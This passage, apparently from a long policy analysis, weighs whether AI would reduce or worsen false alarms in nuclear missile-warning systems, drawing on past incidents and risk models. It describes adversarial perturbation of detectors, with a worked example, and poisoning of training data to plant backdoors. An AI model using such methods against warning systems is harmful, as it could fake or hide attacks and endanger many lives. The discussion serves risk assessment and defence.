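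Bartley Stewart, the data and AI officer at Space Systems Command, said in March 2026 that AI can speed up responses, reduce mental burden and increase confidence in the data. He argued that improving any of these improves decisions (Edwards, 2026, *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making*). However, greater confidence is an improvement only when the data are reliable.

### Four ways to catch a false alarm

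The optimists' proposals rely on four mechanisms, each of which suits only some causes of false alarms. The matches in this table are inferences from the recorded causes, not results from running software on the old data.

| Mechanism | Past false alarms it might have caught | Past false alarms it would probably not have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting objects by speed, shape and altitude | Moon echoes (1960); perhaps the West Coast radar track (October 1979) and the Soviet satellite alarm (1983) | Test data (November 1979), Soviet training launches (March 1980), faulty chip (June 1980), Norwegian rocket (1995) |
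| Matching infrared signatures | Soviet satellite alarm (1983) | Radar errors, real launches, test data, faulty chip |
| Spotting faulty equipment | Faulty chip and test data, if it monitored the computers as well as the sensors | Alarms from real objects |
| An adviser that looks for evidence of a false alarm | Potentially any of them | Any in which its own data contained the same error |

A track is a series of detections that a computer has linked into one moving object. Defense News' *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024) reports that Northrop's software compares each track with proven characteristics such as speed, shape and altitude, which the company's John Stengel calls profiles. Unlike sunlight reflecting off a cloud, a missile accelerates and climbs while its motor burns. Because the model learns from real tracks, it may pick up combinations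 of features that no engineer would have thought to write as a rule.

This works only on harmless things that resemble missiles. In March 1980 the missiles were real, and the problem was the wide area in which the computers calculated that one of them might land. Hruby and Miller suggest training a model on the flight characteristics of different missiles to predict where a missile is going. Their suggestion is meant for new manoeuvring weapons, but the same method might have narrowed the threatened area in 1980, as might a better conventional calculation.

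Northrop built its software for satellite data, but the moon echoes and the West Coast track came from radars, which would need their own classifiers. Odom noted at the time that the West Coast radar already had software that should have distinguished an object falling out of orbit from a missile, so a classifier there would improve on an existing safeguard.

**Matching signatures.** An infrared sensor can record a source's brightness and how it changes. Hruby and Miller propose comparing this signature for a suspected launch with those of earlier launches from the same location. The Soviet alarm of 1983 is the best historical example for this method because it was caused by reflected sunlight, which should match a burning rocket motor poorly. The 1995 alarm came from a radar, so infrared signatures would have helped only if a satellite had also detected the Norwegian rocket.

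But a poor match can mean either that there is no missile or that the missile's type is missing from the library. Hruby and Miller say developers may have to fill such gaps with signatures simulated from physical models of how rocket fuel burns. A cautious designer would therefore use a good match to confirm a launch but hesitate to dismiss an alarm because of a poor match, which would limit how many false alarms the method could remove.

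**Spotting faulty equipment.** Agahi argues that AI could recognise when a warning comes from a faulty sensor, and that this would be especially useful because technical failures have caused several false alarms. The argument is sound in general, but the best-known failures did not happen in sensors. In June 1980 the satellites and radars correctly detected no missiles, but a chip further along the warning system generated false signals of an attack. In 1983 Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, so a routine system check might have missed the problem too.

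Using AI to reduce false alarms is much more promising if the model also monitors the computers and communication lines. If a monitor had flagged the six-second false display of 28 May 1980, engineers might have found the faulty chip before it caused bomber crews to start their engines six days later.

This is perhaps the best historical argument for the optimists, but it only partly supports AI, because ordinary software can also reject a message that contradicts the sensors. The repairs after June 1980 included error checks of that kind. Ordinary software can also fail, as NORAD's first fix did on 6 June. A trained model might recognise faults that nobody had anticipated, but it would have few examples to learn from because, as Hruby and Miller point out, data on failures of warning systems are scarce.

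In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) proposes an algorithm that would check an alert from several independent angles and present the case, if there is one, that no attack is happening. He expects AI to improve the speed and quality of data processing only slightly, because the warning system already does this well. He is more worried about the decision-makers, and quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote that the system reduces their role to endorsing what the sensors and communication systems report.

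Podvig's account of Petrov's night supports the proposal better than Sankaran's, which presents him as relying on intuition. Podvig shows that Petrov also had reasons a program could check, such as the empty satellite picture and the small number of missiles. The Norwegian rocket also supports the proposal, since a program with access to launch notices could have found Norway's in seconds.

Sankaran would use past false alerts and failures as training data. The public record contains far too few cases to train a modern model from scratch, and engineers have since removed several of the faults that caused them. A more practical program would work through the questions that officers asked in the known cases, such as whether a second sensor had detected the attack and whether the predicted impact time had passed. It would also need its own connection to the sensors, because a program that read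 only NORAD's display in November 1979 would have had no reason to doubt the 200 submarine-launched missiles shown there.

A program designed to argue one side may do so even during a real attack. Its objections would be useful only if they were much weaker or rarer when the attack was real. Developers would have to show this with simulated attacks.

### What exists so far

Northrop's False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning software is the most developed public example. The project won $3 million in a Space Force competition and had a total budget of $5.4 million, according to Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*. A proof-of-concept study using more than 100,000 false and real tracks reportedly showed that the software could cut false tracks by 80% without discarding a real event, though it may perform differently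 in service than on stored tracks. If the cut applied to all of the roughly 6,500 potential events that the Space Force tracks each month, the daily number would fall from about 217 to about 43.

Accounts differ on what operators would see. Sodders writes that the software would reduce the false events presented to them. Stengel told Defense News that it would still show a doubtful track, indicate that it did not look like a real missile, and leave the decision to the operator. Hiding such tracks would save operators far more work than labeling them, which would still leave thousands to look at, but operators could not correct the software's mistakes on tracks they never saw.

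The Space Force expected to accept the software for operations by early 2025, and Reim reported that operational use would start that year. It is unclear whether operational use did start then. According to Edwards, the Space Force's examples of custom-built AI in March 2026 included systems that help missile warning operators identify tracked threats. That description would fit Northrop's software, but it doesn't include a product name or any results.

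The Space Force has also accepted a second delivery of software for FORGE, the new ground system for its warning satellites. Space Operations Command describes this software as faster, more accurate and more automated, but software can improve in all three ways without machine learning.

Projects to fuse data from many sources, an idea that also interests China, are harder to assess. Hruby and Miller mention reports of one called Pathfinder, in which NORAD and the Defense Innovation Unit were working on AI to combine military, commercial and government sensor data for early warning. The Defense Innovation Unit's newer *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, from September 2026, is a call for proposals, so it shows what the Pentagon wants to buy but not whether any product can do the job.

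Some of the requirements would help an officer check the software's conclusions. Products must show their reasoning, give confidence scores and record where their data came from. Companies must also document their models, training data and test data so that the government can evaluate them. However, a record of better speed and accuracy than existing systems is listed only as a "differentiator" between proposals. Military Times reported it more strongly, as something contractors should demonstrate.

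### The risk of leaving the system alone

Optimists also argue that the current system will get worse if its software stays the same, because the sensors and the missiles are changing. The United States has begun replacing the sensors, and Albon reports that the Space Force is preparing to field a new warning architecture. Space Systems Command's *USSF's Resilient Missile Warning Program Achieves Critical Design Milestone* describes progress on another group of missile-tracking satellites, which will fly in medium Earth orbit, well below the older satellites.

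The new satellites are partly meant to track hypersonic missiles, according to AFCEA's *Warning Systems Enabled by Medium-Earth Orbit Are Crucial*. These missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way. Hruby and Miller explain that ground radars detect them later in flight than they detect ballistic missiles, and that their manoeuvres make their targets harder to predict. The radar half of the two-sensor check would therefore come late. A different kind of satellite sensor could provide the second confirmation instead, but tracking the whole flight might require dozens or even hundreds of satellites, and people could struggle to process that much data in time.

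More sensitive sensors also pick up more harmless events. Marsh named this as one reason conferences on possible threats increased between 1977 and 1983. Sodders reports that the Space Force expects additional satellites and events in the world to increase the number of tracks again. Miller of the Space Force made a similar argument about the related work of tracking objects in orbit, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that without automation an overloaded operator "picks their favorite" source and neglects the others.

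The invented detector from earlier shows how an increase in harmless events can lead to more missed launches. With its threshold at 1, it raised a false alarm on 159 of every 1,000 harmless events and missed 16 of every 100 launches. Suppose that new satellites triple the number of harmless events, and that the crews can't handle more false alarms than before. The detector can now report only 53 of every 1,000 harmless events, so its threshold must rise to about 1.62. At that setting it misses 35 of every 100 launches, while the better detector in the same example would miss about one.

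The calculation is somewhat unfair to the existing system, because extra satellites can also check one another's detections. The Space Force could also hire more people. Lieutenant General Gregory Gagnon, who commands its combat forces, has called for more personnel in general, according to DVIDS, but extra staff would not help much with a task that must be finished in seconds. The growth in data is a strong argument for more automation but a weaker one for machine learning in particular, since the newest missiles have the least training data. Hruby and Miller concede that simulated flights are no substitute for large amounts of real data.

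### What the view must assume

The optimists' case depends on improvements near the sensors leading to fewer false alarms at the conferences. Northrop's software addresses one kind of error, in which a computer mistakes harmless infrared signals for missiles. Of the seven main incidents in the record, only the Soviet alarm of 1983 clearly began that way. Fewer false tracks might also leave crews more alert to other errors, but there isn't enough public data to estimate how large that benefit would be.

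They also need developers to learn about new missiles before an enemy attacks with them. Stengel says Northrop must update the training scenarios as countries modify their weapons or introduce new ones. An enemy planning a surprise attack would have a strong reason to hide such changes.

Officers would also have to keep their direct view of the sensors, because it showed that the displays of November 1979 and June 1980 were false. A fusion system that replaced the separate feeds with one combined picture could remove the check that worked best.

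Finally, governments would have to use any time they gained to check alarms. Hruby and Miller estimate that leaders would have about 15 minutes to make a decision in an intercontinental missile attack, and they count extra time as a benefit of AI. One way they suggest to gain time is to send an alert after a satellite detects a launch from a site where preparations had already been seen, without waiting for other sensors to confirm it. Leaders would then have as much time as possible to decide, but they would also receive some false alarms that radar would have caught.

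## The case that AI would add new and worse errors

Fewer false alarms make the world safer only if officers can still recognise the ones that remain. Critics of AI in early warning doubt that officers could recognise an AI system's false alarms. Officers could reject the false missile counts of June 1980 partly because the numbers made no sense. An AI model is trained to produce outputs that resemble correct answers, so its mistakes may resemble them too. For example, it might report a single track with a believable launch site and a high confidence score.

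Higgins (2025) states this worry most directly in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, a brief blog post for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. He warns that AI warning systems might "draw false conclusions that appear accurate". He asserts this more than he argues for it, but a small calculation makes the claim precise.

The danger from false alarms is roughly the number that reach officers multiplied by the share that officers fail to recognise as false. If 100 false alarms reach a conference and officers fail to recognise one in 1,000, the expected number of uncaught alarms is 0.1. If a new system cuts the number of false alarms to 20 but officers then fail to recognise more than five in 1,000, the danger rises despite the 80% cut.

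However, the uncaught share can rise without the new system doing any harm. If the software removed only errors that officers would have caught anyway, the share would rise fivefold but the danger would stay the same. The critics have to show that a trained model would create convincing errors of its own or weaken the checks that catch errors.

Older systems have also made believable errors, and trained models can make ridiculous ones, which weakens the contrast between them. The test data of November 1979 looked like a real attack, and the West Coast radar track a month earlier showed a single missile with a believable point of impact. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, describes image-recognition models that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles after researchers slightly altered the images. He says a human operator would easily avoid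 such mistakes.

Anyone who can see the bus would spot this kind of mistake, but someone who receives only the word "ostrich" has no reason to doubt it. Whether an officer believes a model's error therefore depends heavily on what else the officer can see.

Few of these critics want to keep AI out of early warning altogether. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House, accepts that AI could give leaders more time, but fears that it could also report an attack that is not happening. None of the critics discussed here cites a false nuclear alarm that a trained model caused. They base their arguments on how such models work and how the models have failed in other uses. Some of the failures they describe apply to only one of the two kinds of AI.

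| Source of error | Narrow classifier | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Yes, such as a new missile | Yes, and no real nuclear missile attack exists to learn from |
| Misleading confidence | Yes, though developers can check it against past tracks | Yes, and it is harder to check |
| Hidden reasons | Yes, but an officer may be able to inspect the track | Yes, across many sources at once |
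| Deception | Altered signals or training data | Also false documents and hidden instructions |
| Invented content | No | Yes, if it generates text |
| Loss of independence | Only if it combines different sensors | Yes, if it replaces separate assessments |

### Unfamiliar inputs and misleading confidence

A classifier uses its training examples to divide all possible inputs into regions, one for each label. An input unlike any of the examples still falls into some region, so the model labels it. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that is fitted too closely to Russian and Chinese missiles and misclassifies a new North Korean one. Developers can add simulated launches to the training data, but the simulations depend on intelligence about foreign missiles. If the intelligence is wrong, the model will learn the error, and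 there may be few real launches to expose it.

Critics often say that training data are scarce, which is more true of general models than of narrow ones. Satellites regularly record test launches, and Northrop's study used more than 100,000 real and false tracks. A classifier that only has to recognise a burning rocket can learn from such data, but a general model that has to judge whether a nuclear missile attack is under way has no real attack to learn from. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that even nuclear crises have been too few to provide much training data.

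Messmer raises the related problem that peacetime data may differ from crisis data, which could affect narrow classifiers as well. A conventional war would fill the satellites' view with fires, explosions and short-range rockets, and a filter trained in quieter years might misclassify them. New satellites would also change the data, even if the missiles stayed the same.

One reply is that older software has the same weakness. Horowitz and colleagues note that programs that follow written rules often perform poorly in situations their designers did not foresee. Engineers can also add a check that measures how far a new input lies from the training examples and refers unusual inputs to a person. Such a check might have caught the North Korean missile. It would help less in a war, when a large share of inputs might be unusual and operators would have little time to review them.

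Confidence scores are meant to show people when a model is likely to be wrong. A model is calibrated if its scores match its accuracy, so that 95% of the tracks it scores at 95% are missiles. Neural networks, which learn patterns from examples through layers of adjustable calculations, are often overconfident after training.

Developers commonly correct a model's overconfidence by dividing its raw score by a constant. Suppose the model turns a raw score z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so that a score of 4 becomes 98%. If only 88% of past tracks with that score were missiles, dividing the score by 2 corrects the probability to 88%. But developers choose the constant from past data, so it may be wrong for a type of missile that nobody has seen before, which is when officers would most need an accurate probability.

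A wrong confidence score could have serious effects because, according to Falcone and colleagues, the White House receives an alert when the sensor data indicate "medium or high confidence" in a threat. Misleading confidence was already a problem in 1979, with the North Dakota radar. In ordinary conditions, a calibrated classifier would probably do better than that radar did.

### Reasons that nobody can check in time

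According to Messmer, rule-based systems give consistent, reproducible results, whereas a neural network's decisions are hard to explain and not always repeatable. The lack of repeatability is mainly a problem with language models, which usually generate text partly at random. A classifier with fixed parameters will normally give the same answer to the same input.

A neural network's answers can be difficult to explain. Tamburrini compares how people and networks recognise a cat. A person looks for whiskers, ears and a tail, while a network may rely on scattered groups of pixels that mean nothing to a human. An officer who asks why the model has reported a missile may therefore get no usable explanation.

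Operators also have very little time to question a warning. Falcone and colleagues imagine an operator in 2028 who has less than two minutes to evaluate and report one. He used to check each alarm against the raw sensor data, but a modernised system no longer shows him that data. Tamburrini argues that people must verify the model's answers because even a rare mistake could be catastrophic, and that doing so may use up the time the model saved.

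That is a good objection to the claim that AI would give leaders more time. It is weaker against using a classifier to reduce routine work, because operators could accept the classifier's judgment on most harmless tracks and save their checks for the alarms. They would then be relying on the classifier not to discard a real missile.

People may also reject a correct warning if they can't see the reasoning behind it. Su and colleagues cite Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in internet governance, who argues that a lack of transparency in AI-enabled nuclear control systems would make people doubt their decisions in an emergency. In a real attack, such doubts could use up the few minutes in which the warning was useful.

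The best reply is that an officer who can examine the model's inputs doesn't need to understand the model. Petrov's crew could not inspect the software's reasoning in 1983, but they could see that the satellite picture showed no missile. The system's designers in the 2028 scenario chose to hide the raw data, which a trained model does not require. But this reply works much better for a classifier that has labelled one track than for a general model that has drawn on hundreds of reports.

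### Deception by an adversary

An enemy can study a model and design inputs to fool it. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that altered data could make a neural network give a wrong answer with high confidence. Training the network on such examples helped somewhat, but the group knew of no complete solution.

Changes too small for a person to notice can have a large effect on a detector's score. Suppose a simplified detector's score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and the weights average 0.01 in size. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.02, always in the direction that raises the score. The score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. In the invented detector from earlier, harmless events scored 0 on average and launches scored 2, so this change would give an average harmless event the score of an average launch.

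This would be much harder to do to a satellite than to a photograph. The attacker would need to know a good deal about the model and control what it receives. Nobody on the ground can adjust individual pixels in a satellite 22,000 miles away, but an enemy might change how a missile's motor burns or break into the computers that carry the data.

Falcone and colleagues distinguish two reasons for feeding false data into a warning system. A major nuclear power would be more likely to hide real missiles, to leave Washington less time to respond. A weaker state or a terrorist group would be more likely to fake an attack, perhaps to start a war between other countries. Both kinds of deception are possible with existing computers.

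An enemy can also tamper with a model's training data long before an attack. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, warns that poisoned data can plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that the attacker can trigger later. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), similarly warns that attacks on a model's integrity could cause critical errors in threat assessment. That paper is mainly about AI outside nuclear systems, so it supports the general mechanism more than any claim about missile warning.

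The memo recommends testing both the models and their operators with simulated attacks. Developers can also guard the training data, which is easier for a classifier trained on the military's own tracks than for a general model trained on text from the internet. The two-sensor check adds protection, since an enemy who has fooled the satellites must still fool the radars.

### Invented content

Language models sometimes state false things fluently and with apparent confidence, which researchers call confabulation or hallucination. The memo treats this as a problem of generative AI, meaning models that produce new content such as text. A classifier that chooses between "missile" and "not a missile" can choose wrongly, but it cannot make up a radar report.

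A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, and a likely sentence can be false. Suppose a model is summarising the evidence for a threat assessment conference. Accounts of missile launches often include radar confirmation of the satellite's detection, so the model might write that radar had confirmed this one, although no radar had reported anything. The error would be plausible, and it would supply the fact that officers rely on to tell a real attack from a false alarm.

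Su and colleagues report doubts about whether language models could give sound advice under the pressure of a nuclear crisis. They cite studies and war games in which the models contributed to escalation or nuclear use. Those results are about what to do in a crisis, and a model that gives reckless advice may still summarise a radar report correctly. The main study they cite is also from 2024, and language models have changed a lot since then.

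Developers can require a model to link each statement to the record that supports it, and the Pentagon recently asked for fusion software that gives the source of all data. An officer could then quickly see when no radar report supported a claimed radar confirmation. The memo adds that developers should measure confabulation on data like those the model would process in service, since public tests may not predict how it would handle classified material. A simpler protection is to keep language models out of the path between the sensors and the conferences. According to the memo, early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, and these would not confabulate.

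### One model in place of two sensors

The two-sensor check depends on separate reports from satellites and radars, but a fusion model combines their data into one assessment. If the model is wrong, an officer can no longer catch the error by comparing the two reports, and may see a high-confidence result without knowing that only one type of sensor detected anything.

Participants in a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists said that using AI to integrate data from early-warning sites might make accidental errors more likely. They did not agree on whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous overall. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises the discussion.

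Fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, speed up detection and keep working when a sensor fails. But this last advantage conflicts with the two-sensor check. A system designed to give a confident answer after losing its radars can also give one when the radars are working and detect nothing, unless its designers make it treat a missing report differently from a report of no missile.

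### The case of China

China may be building a system with this weakness. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, concludes that China "likely lacks" the two-sensor check. China does have the equipment for such a check. The US Defense Department assesses that it has large warning radars and infrared satellites, and that it could launch a counterstrike before an enemy's first warheads explode.

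Richter and Tom argue that China prefers to filter out false alarms with technology, because political or regulatory safeguards would slow its response. They offer three main kinds of evidence:

- Chinese military writing stresses speed. A 2020 military textbook calls for rapid response and missiles on high alert, with very little mention of false alarms. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that their authors worried mainly about missed attacks.
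- Research on false alarms is mostly technical. Several studies by people with military affiliations examine what causes them in infrared satellites and how to suppress them.
- Chinese researchers are working on fusion. One study, by people linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang, aimed to make detection faster and more automatic by combining data from several sensors.

None of this shows what rules Chinese officers follow. Researchers can publish work on fusion that no command centre uses, and a government may keep its safeguards secret. Richter and Tom state their conclusions more firmly in their summary than their evidence supports, since they acknowledge that fusion does not rule out a two-sensor check and that it is difficult to judge with high confidence whether China has one. Su and colleagues describe China's growing network of warning sensors but write that AI has not yet been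 directly associated with these efforts.

A similar selection of American documents could give a misleading picture of the United States. Tamburrini quotes a US government commission that recommended AI for "multi-sensor fusion", and the Space Force wants its FORGE ground system to fuse data. Yet the United States officially keeps the two-sensor check. The comparison with China is imperfect because American officials discuss the check openly, but it shows that interest in fusion is weak evidence that a country lacks the check.

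Some Chinese evidence also points the other way. A writer in the military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation, and Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have such a system. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned that higher nuclear readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more likely. The Chinese case is therefore best read as a plausible account of how a country could lose the two-sensor check without deciding to abandon it.

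### Keeping the checks separate

Richter and Tom also describe what would change their minds, including separate AI assessments for each type of sensor and evidence that the fused result only advises officers and is not the basis for using nuclear weapons. Both arrangements are also practical ways to prevent the loss of independence. One model could assess the satellite data and another the radar data, and officers would see both answers before any combined one.

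Higgins similarly suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. But these algorithms can still make the same mistake. If developers train them all on simulations based on the same wrong intelligence about a missile, they may all misread it.

He also wants warning systems to keep working without AI, in case it fails or becomes unavailable. A government could go further and run the old system permanently beside the new one. Officers would need a rule for what to do when the two systems disagree. In the earlier example of two independent detectors, requiring both to report a launch led to 25 false alarms per 1,000 harmless events and 29 misses per 100 launches. Accepting a report from either one would reduce the misses to three but increase the false alarms to 292. Running two systems gives officers more information, but someone must still decide which kind of error to accept.

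A parallel system also has to remain usable, which means maintaining the old software and keeping its operators in practice. If they come to trust the new system and stop looking at the old one, they will no longer be comparing the two.

### Fail-safe reviews that cover AI

A government can't apply these protections unless it knows where its warning system uses trained models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls on every nuclear-armed country to find out. Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the group, is less hopeful than Hruby and Miller were in their report for it. She argues that promising to keep people in control is not enough if those people depend on AI-generated assessments.

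A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent examination of how well a country's nuclear systems guard against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Williams argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that adequate testing is possible. She adds that the people who build the most advanced models tend to know little about how nuclear forces work, and many of the officers and officials responsible for those forces know little about advanced AI.

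The United States recently set a precedent. US law required the defense secretary to commission an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. The mandate dates from 2022 and the review ended in 2024, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. The Initiative and its partners have since held workshops with experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan to encourage similar reviews.

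For missile warning, reviewers could start by tracing one alarm from the sensor to the conference. They would record each point at which a model discards, labels or combines data, and check whether officers can still see what each sensor reported. This could reveal, before an alarm does, that a two-sensor check has been lost, though it would not show how often the models are wrong. A government could do the review in secret and without negotiating with its rivals, but outsiders would then have to trust its claim that the review was thorough.

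## The case that launch policy matters more than the error rate

Optimists and critics of AI in early warning mostly argue about how many false alarms would reach officers and how convincing they would be. A third group thinks this matters less than what a government plans to do when an alarm arrives. A false alarm can start a nuclear war only if a leader launches missiles because of it. Even a poor detector is fairly safe if leaders have an hour to check and no plan to fire before a warhead lands, but a very good detector may be unsafe if they have only three minutes.

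Supporters of this view, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), call it self-deception to assume after each failure that better equipment and training will be enough. They doubt that diligence and luck can last indefinitely when nine states have nuclear weapons and their leaders would have only minutes to decide. NTI also published Hruby and Miller's hopeful report on AI. The two positions are compatible, since a government could buy better detectors and also give itself more time.

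The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit the argument. Officers responded to some of them by starting bomber engines or sending up aircraft, and no harm followed because they could reverse those steps. Marsh points out that commanders can recall bombers from their holding positions but not ballistic missiles. A leader who has to fire before impact also loses the most conclusive check available, which is waiting to see whether anything lands. Marsh writes that officers will probably end the conference if the predicted time of impact passes and nothing has landed.

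### Two ways to launch before impact

People who model accidental war mathematically split launch on warning, in the broad sense used so far, into two policies. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) use "launch on warning" for a policy in which evidence from one type of sensor, satellite or radar, is enough for a leader to decide, and "launch under attack" for a policy that requires evidence from both. Despite its name, launch under attack also means firing before any warhead has landed. "One-sensor launch" and "two-sensor launch" are clearer names.

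Marsh calculated how much time a president would have left after waiting for the second sensor to confirm an attack. For an intercontinental missile with a 30-minute flight, satellites report the launch after about two minutes, computers take 30 seconds to evaluate it, and radar confirms it three to seven minutes later. Crews then need at least three minutes to carry out a launch order, though Marsh thought six minutes was more realistic once she allowed for shock and confusion. That leaves the president 14 to 21 minutes. For a submarine-launched missile with a 12-minute flight, the president has three minutes at best, and none if the radar confirms late or the crews need six minutes.

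In the *Appendix and Supplement* to their article, Barrett and colleagues list the decision times they used, which they based on a 1986 model. The table shows the most likely value for each case.

| Country receiving the warning | Type of missile | Two-sensor launch | One-sensor launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Intercontinental | 15.25 minutes | 20.25 minutes |
| United States | Submarine-launched | None | 3.25 minutes |
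| Russia | Intercontinental | 11 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Russia | Submarine-launched | None | None |

A government that insists on being able to fire before impact is therefore under pressure to drop the two-sensor check when submarines are close. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries require two sensors in calm periods and only one in a crisis. They acknowledge that people dispute whether and when either country has used these policies, and that defence planners may deliberately keep this unclear.

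There is some evidence for the change in a crisis. The appendix quotes Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of these justified a high-confidence assessment. In a severe crisis the intelligence might already point towards an attack, so one faulty sensor could supply the second sign. Blair also wrote that in a crisis NORAD would treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a positive indication of attack.

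Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers* describes a scenario in which a Russian satellite detects flares near American missile fields, and then a piece of orbital debris destroys it before it can send more data. Russian officers have to decide whether they have seen a launch followed by sabotage or a fire followed by an accident. A better classifier might help them identify the flares, but it could not help them determine why the satellite had gone silent.

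### One year or 19,467 years

Marsh's thesis compares the two policies. She counted six false alarms in six years and concluded that, under one-sensor launch, the expected time until an accidental nuclear war is at least one year if the president chooses to retaliate.

Under two-sensor launch, a mistaken launch requires two separate false alarms that overlap for long enough to carry it out. She assumed that false alarms occur at random at a steady rate of one a year, and that the second must come within 27 minutes of the first. The chance is 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, which gives an expected wait of about 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, the window is nine minutes and the expected wait is about 58,400 years.

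If this were right, the choice of policy would matter more than any improvement in detectors. Cutting false alarms by 80% would lengthen the one-year wait to five years, while requiring a second sensor would lengthen it to thousands of years, though neither figure should be taken literally.

The one-year figure is based on the assumption that every alarm could have persuaded a president. But Marsh reports that the sensor sites had confirmed none of the six, so none met her condition for launching on warning. She did call the figure a lower bound, but it is a very loose one.

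The 19,467-year figure depends on the two sensors failing independently. If one satellite false alarm in 100 came from something that also fooled the radars, such a double alarm would occur about once a century at Marsh's rate. In Barrett's examples, a conventionally armed missile built from an old nuclear one would look genuine to both sensors, as would some of the ballistic missiles that more countries now own. The two-sensor check also doesn't stop errors that arise outside the sensors, such as those caused by the faulty chip in 1980.

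Marsh's method also implies that the detector matters more than her comparison suggests. Under two-sensor launch, the rate of chance overlaps is proportional to the square of the alarm rate, so cutting alarms by 80% would make overlaps 25 times rarer. But once a government requires both sensors, shared errors probably matter much more than chance overlaps, and a new system would help most by making shared errors rarer.

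### The chance of an unresolved alarm in a crisis

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the sequence from a first alarm to a launch and found that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning. They also saw evidence that both superpowers expected to be forced to adopt it. Using NORAD's data on false alarms, they concluded that an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50% of the time during a lengthy crisis.

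This is the chance of a sufficiently severe alarm once a long crisis has begun. It is not a yearly chance of war, because Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often crises occur. Marsh also objected that Sennott and Crissey's earlier version of the model made retaliation automatic if officers failed to resolve an alarm before the last moment to fire, although a president could still refuse.

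The central idea is that officers may not resolve an alarm before leaders have to decide. Barrett and colleagues later expressed this as a formula. If officers take y minutes on average to resolve an alarm and leaders have w minutes to decide, the share of alarms still unresolved when time runs out is e^(−w/y). The formula assumes that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, in which most alarms end quickly and very long ones are rare.

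The formula can show when a better detector would help. Suppose a crisis lasts 30 days and possible-threat conferences occur at the 1983 rate of 255 a year, which gives about 21 conferences. Suppose also that officers take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve each one, which is the most likely value in the 2013 appendix. The table gives the chance that at least one conference remains unresolved when time runs out. The calculation is only an illustration and does not reproduce the 1986 result.

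| Decision time | Present system | 80% fewer alarms | Same alarms, resolved twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.25 minutes | 6% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 15.25 minutes | 24% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 3.25 minutes | Over 99% | 81% | 96% |
| None | Nearly 100% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

With three minutes or less, neither fewer alarms nor faster checking makes a leader safe from an unresolved alarm, so the third view is right about submarine missiles. With 15 minutes or more, both help a great deal, and faster checking helps more. An AI system that helped officers dismiss alarms quickly could therefore be more useful than one that filtered out most alarms, but only if launch policy had already given the officers some time.

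The smallest numbers in the last column are the least reliable because they depend on the exponential assumption. If the average alarm takes 3.5 minutes, only about one in 9,000 should last longer than 32 minutes, yet the conference of 3 June 1980 ended 32 minutes after the first false display. Officers had stopped believing the alarm long before that, so the case is ambiguous, but it suggests that difficult alarms may last longer than the formula predicts. Barrett and colleagues say that the assumption came mainly from mathematical reasoning and that someone should check it against data.

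### The 2013 model

Barrett and colleagues went further by estimating the yearly chance of an inadvertent launch by the United States or Russia. They built a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back through the events and failures that must combine to cause it. For an ordinary false alarm to cause a launch in a calm period, it must reach a threat assessment conference, officers must promote it to a missile attack conference, and a leader must decide to launch. In a crisis, a missile display conference that officers fail to resolve in time also counts as a serious warning. A separate branch covers a nuclear terrorist attack that one country mistakes for an attack by the other.

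False alarms enter the tree as a Poisson process, arriving independently at a constant average rate. If x is the rate per year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−xt). The launch rate along one branch is the alarm rate multiplied by the probability of each failure that must follow. Adding up the branches gives the total launch rate.

Most of these quantities are uncertain, so the model draws each from a range and repeats the calculation 10,000 times. The main inputs were:

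- **Alarms.** Each year has either no threat assessment conferences or two, and between 43 and 255 possible-threat display conferences, as in the American record for 1977 to 1983.
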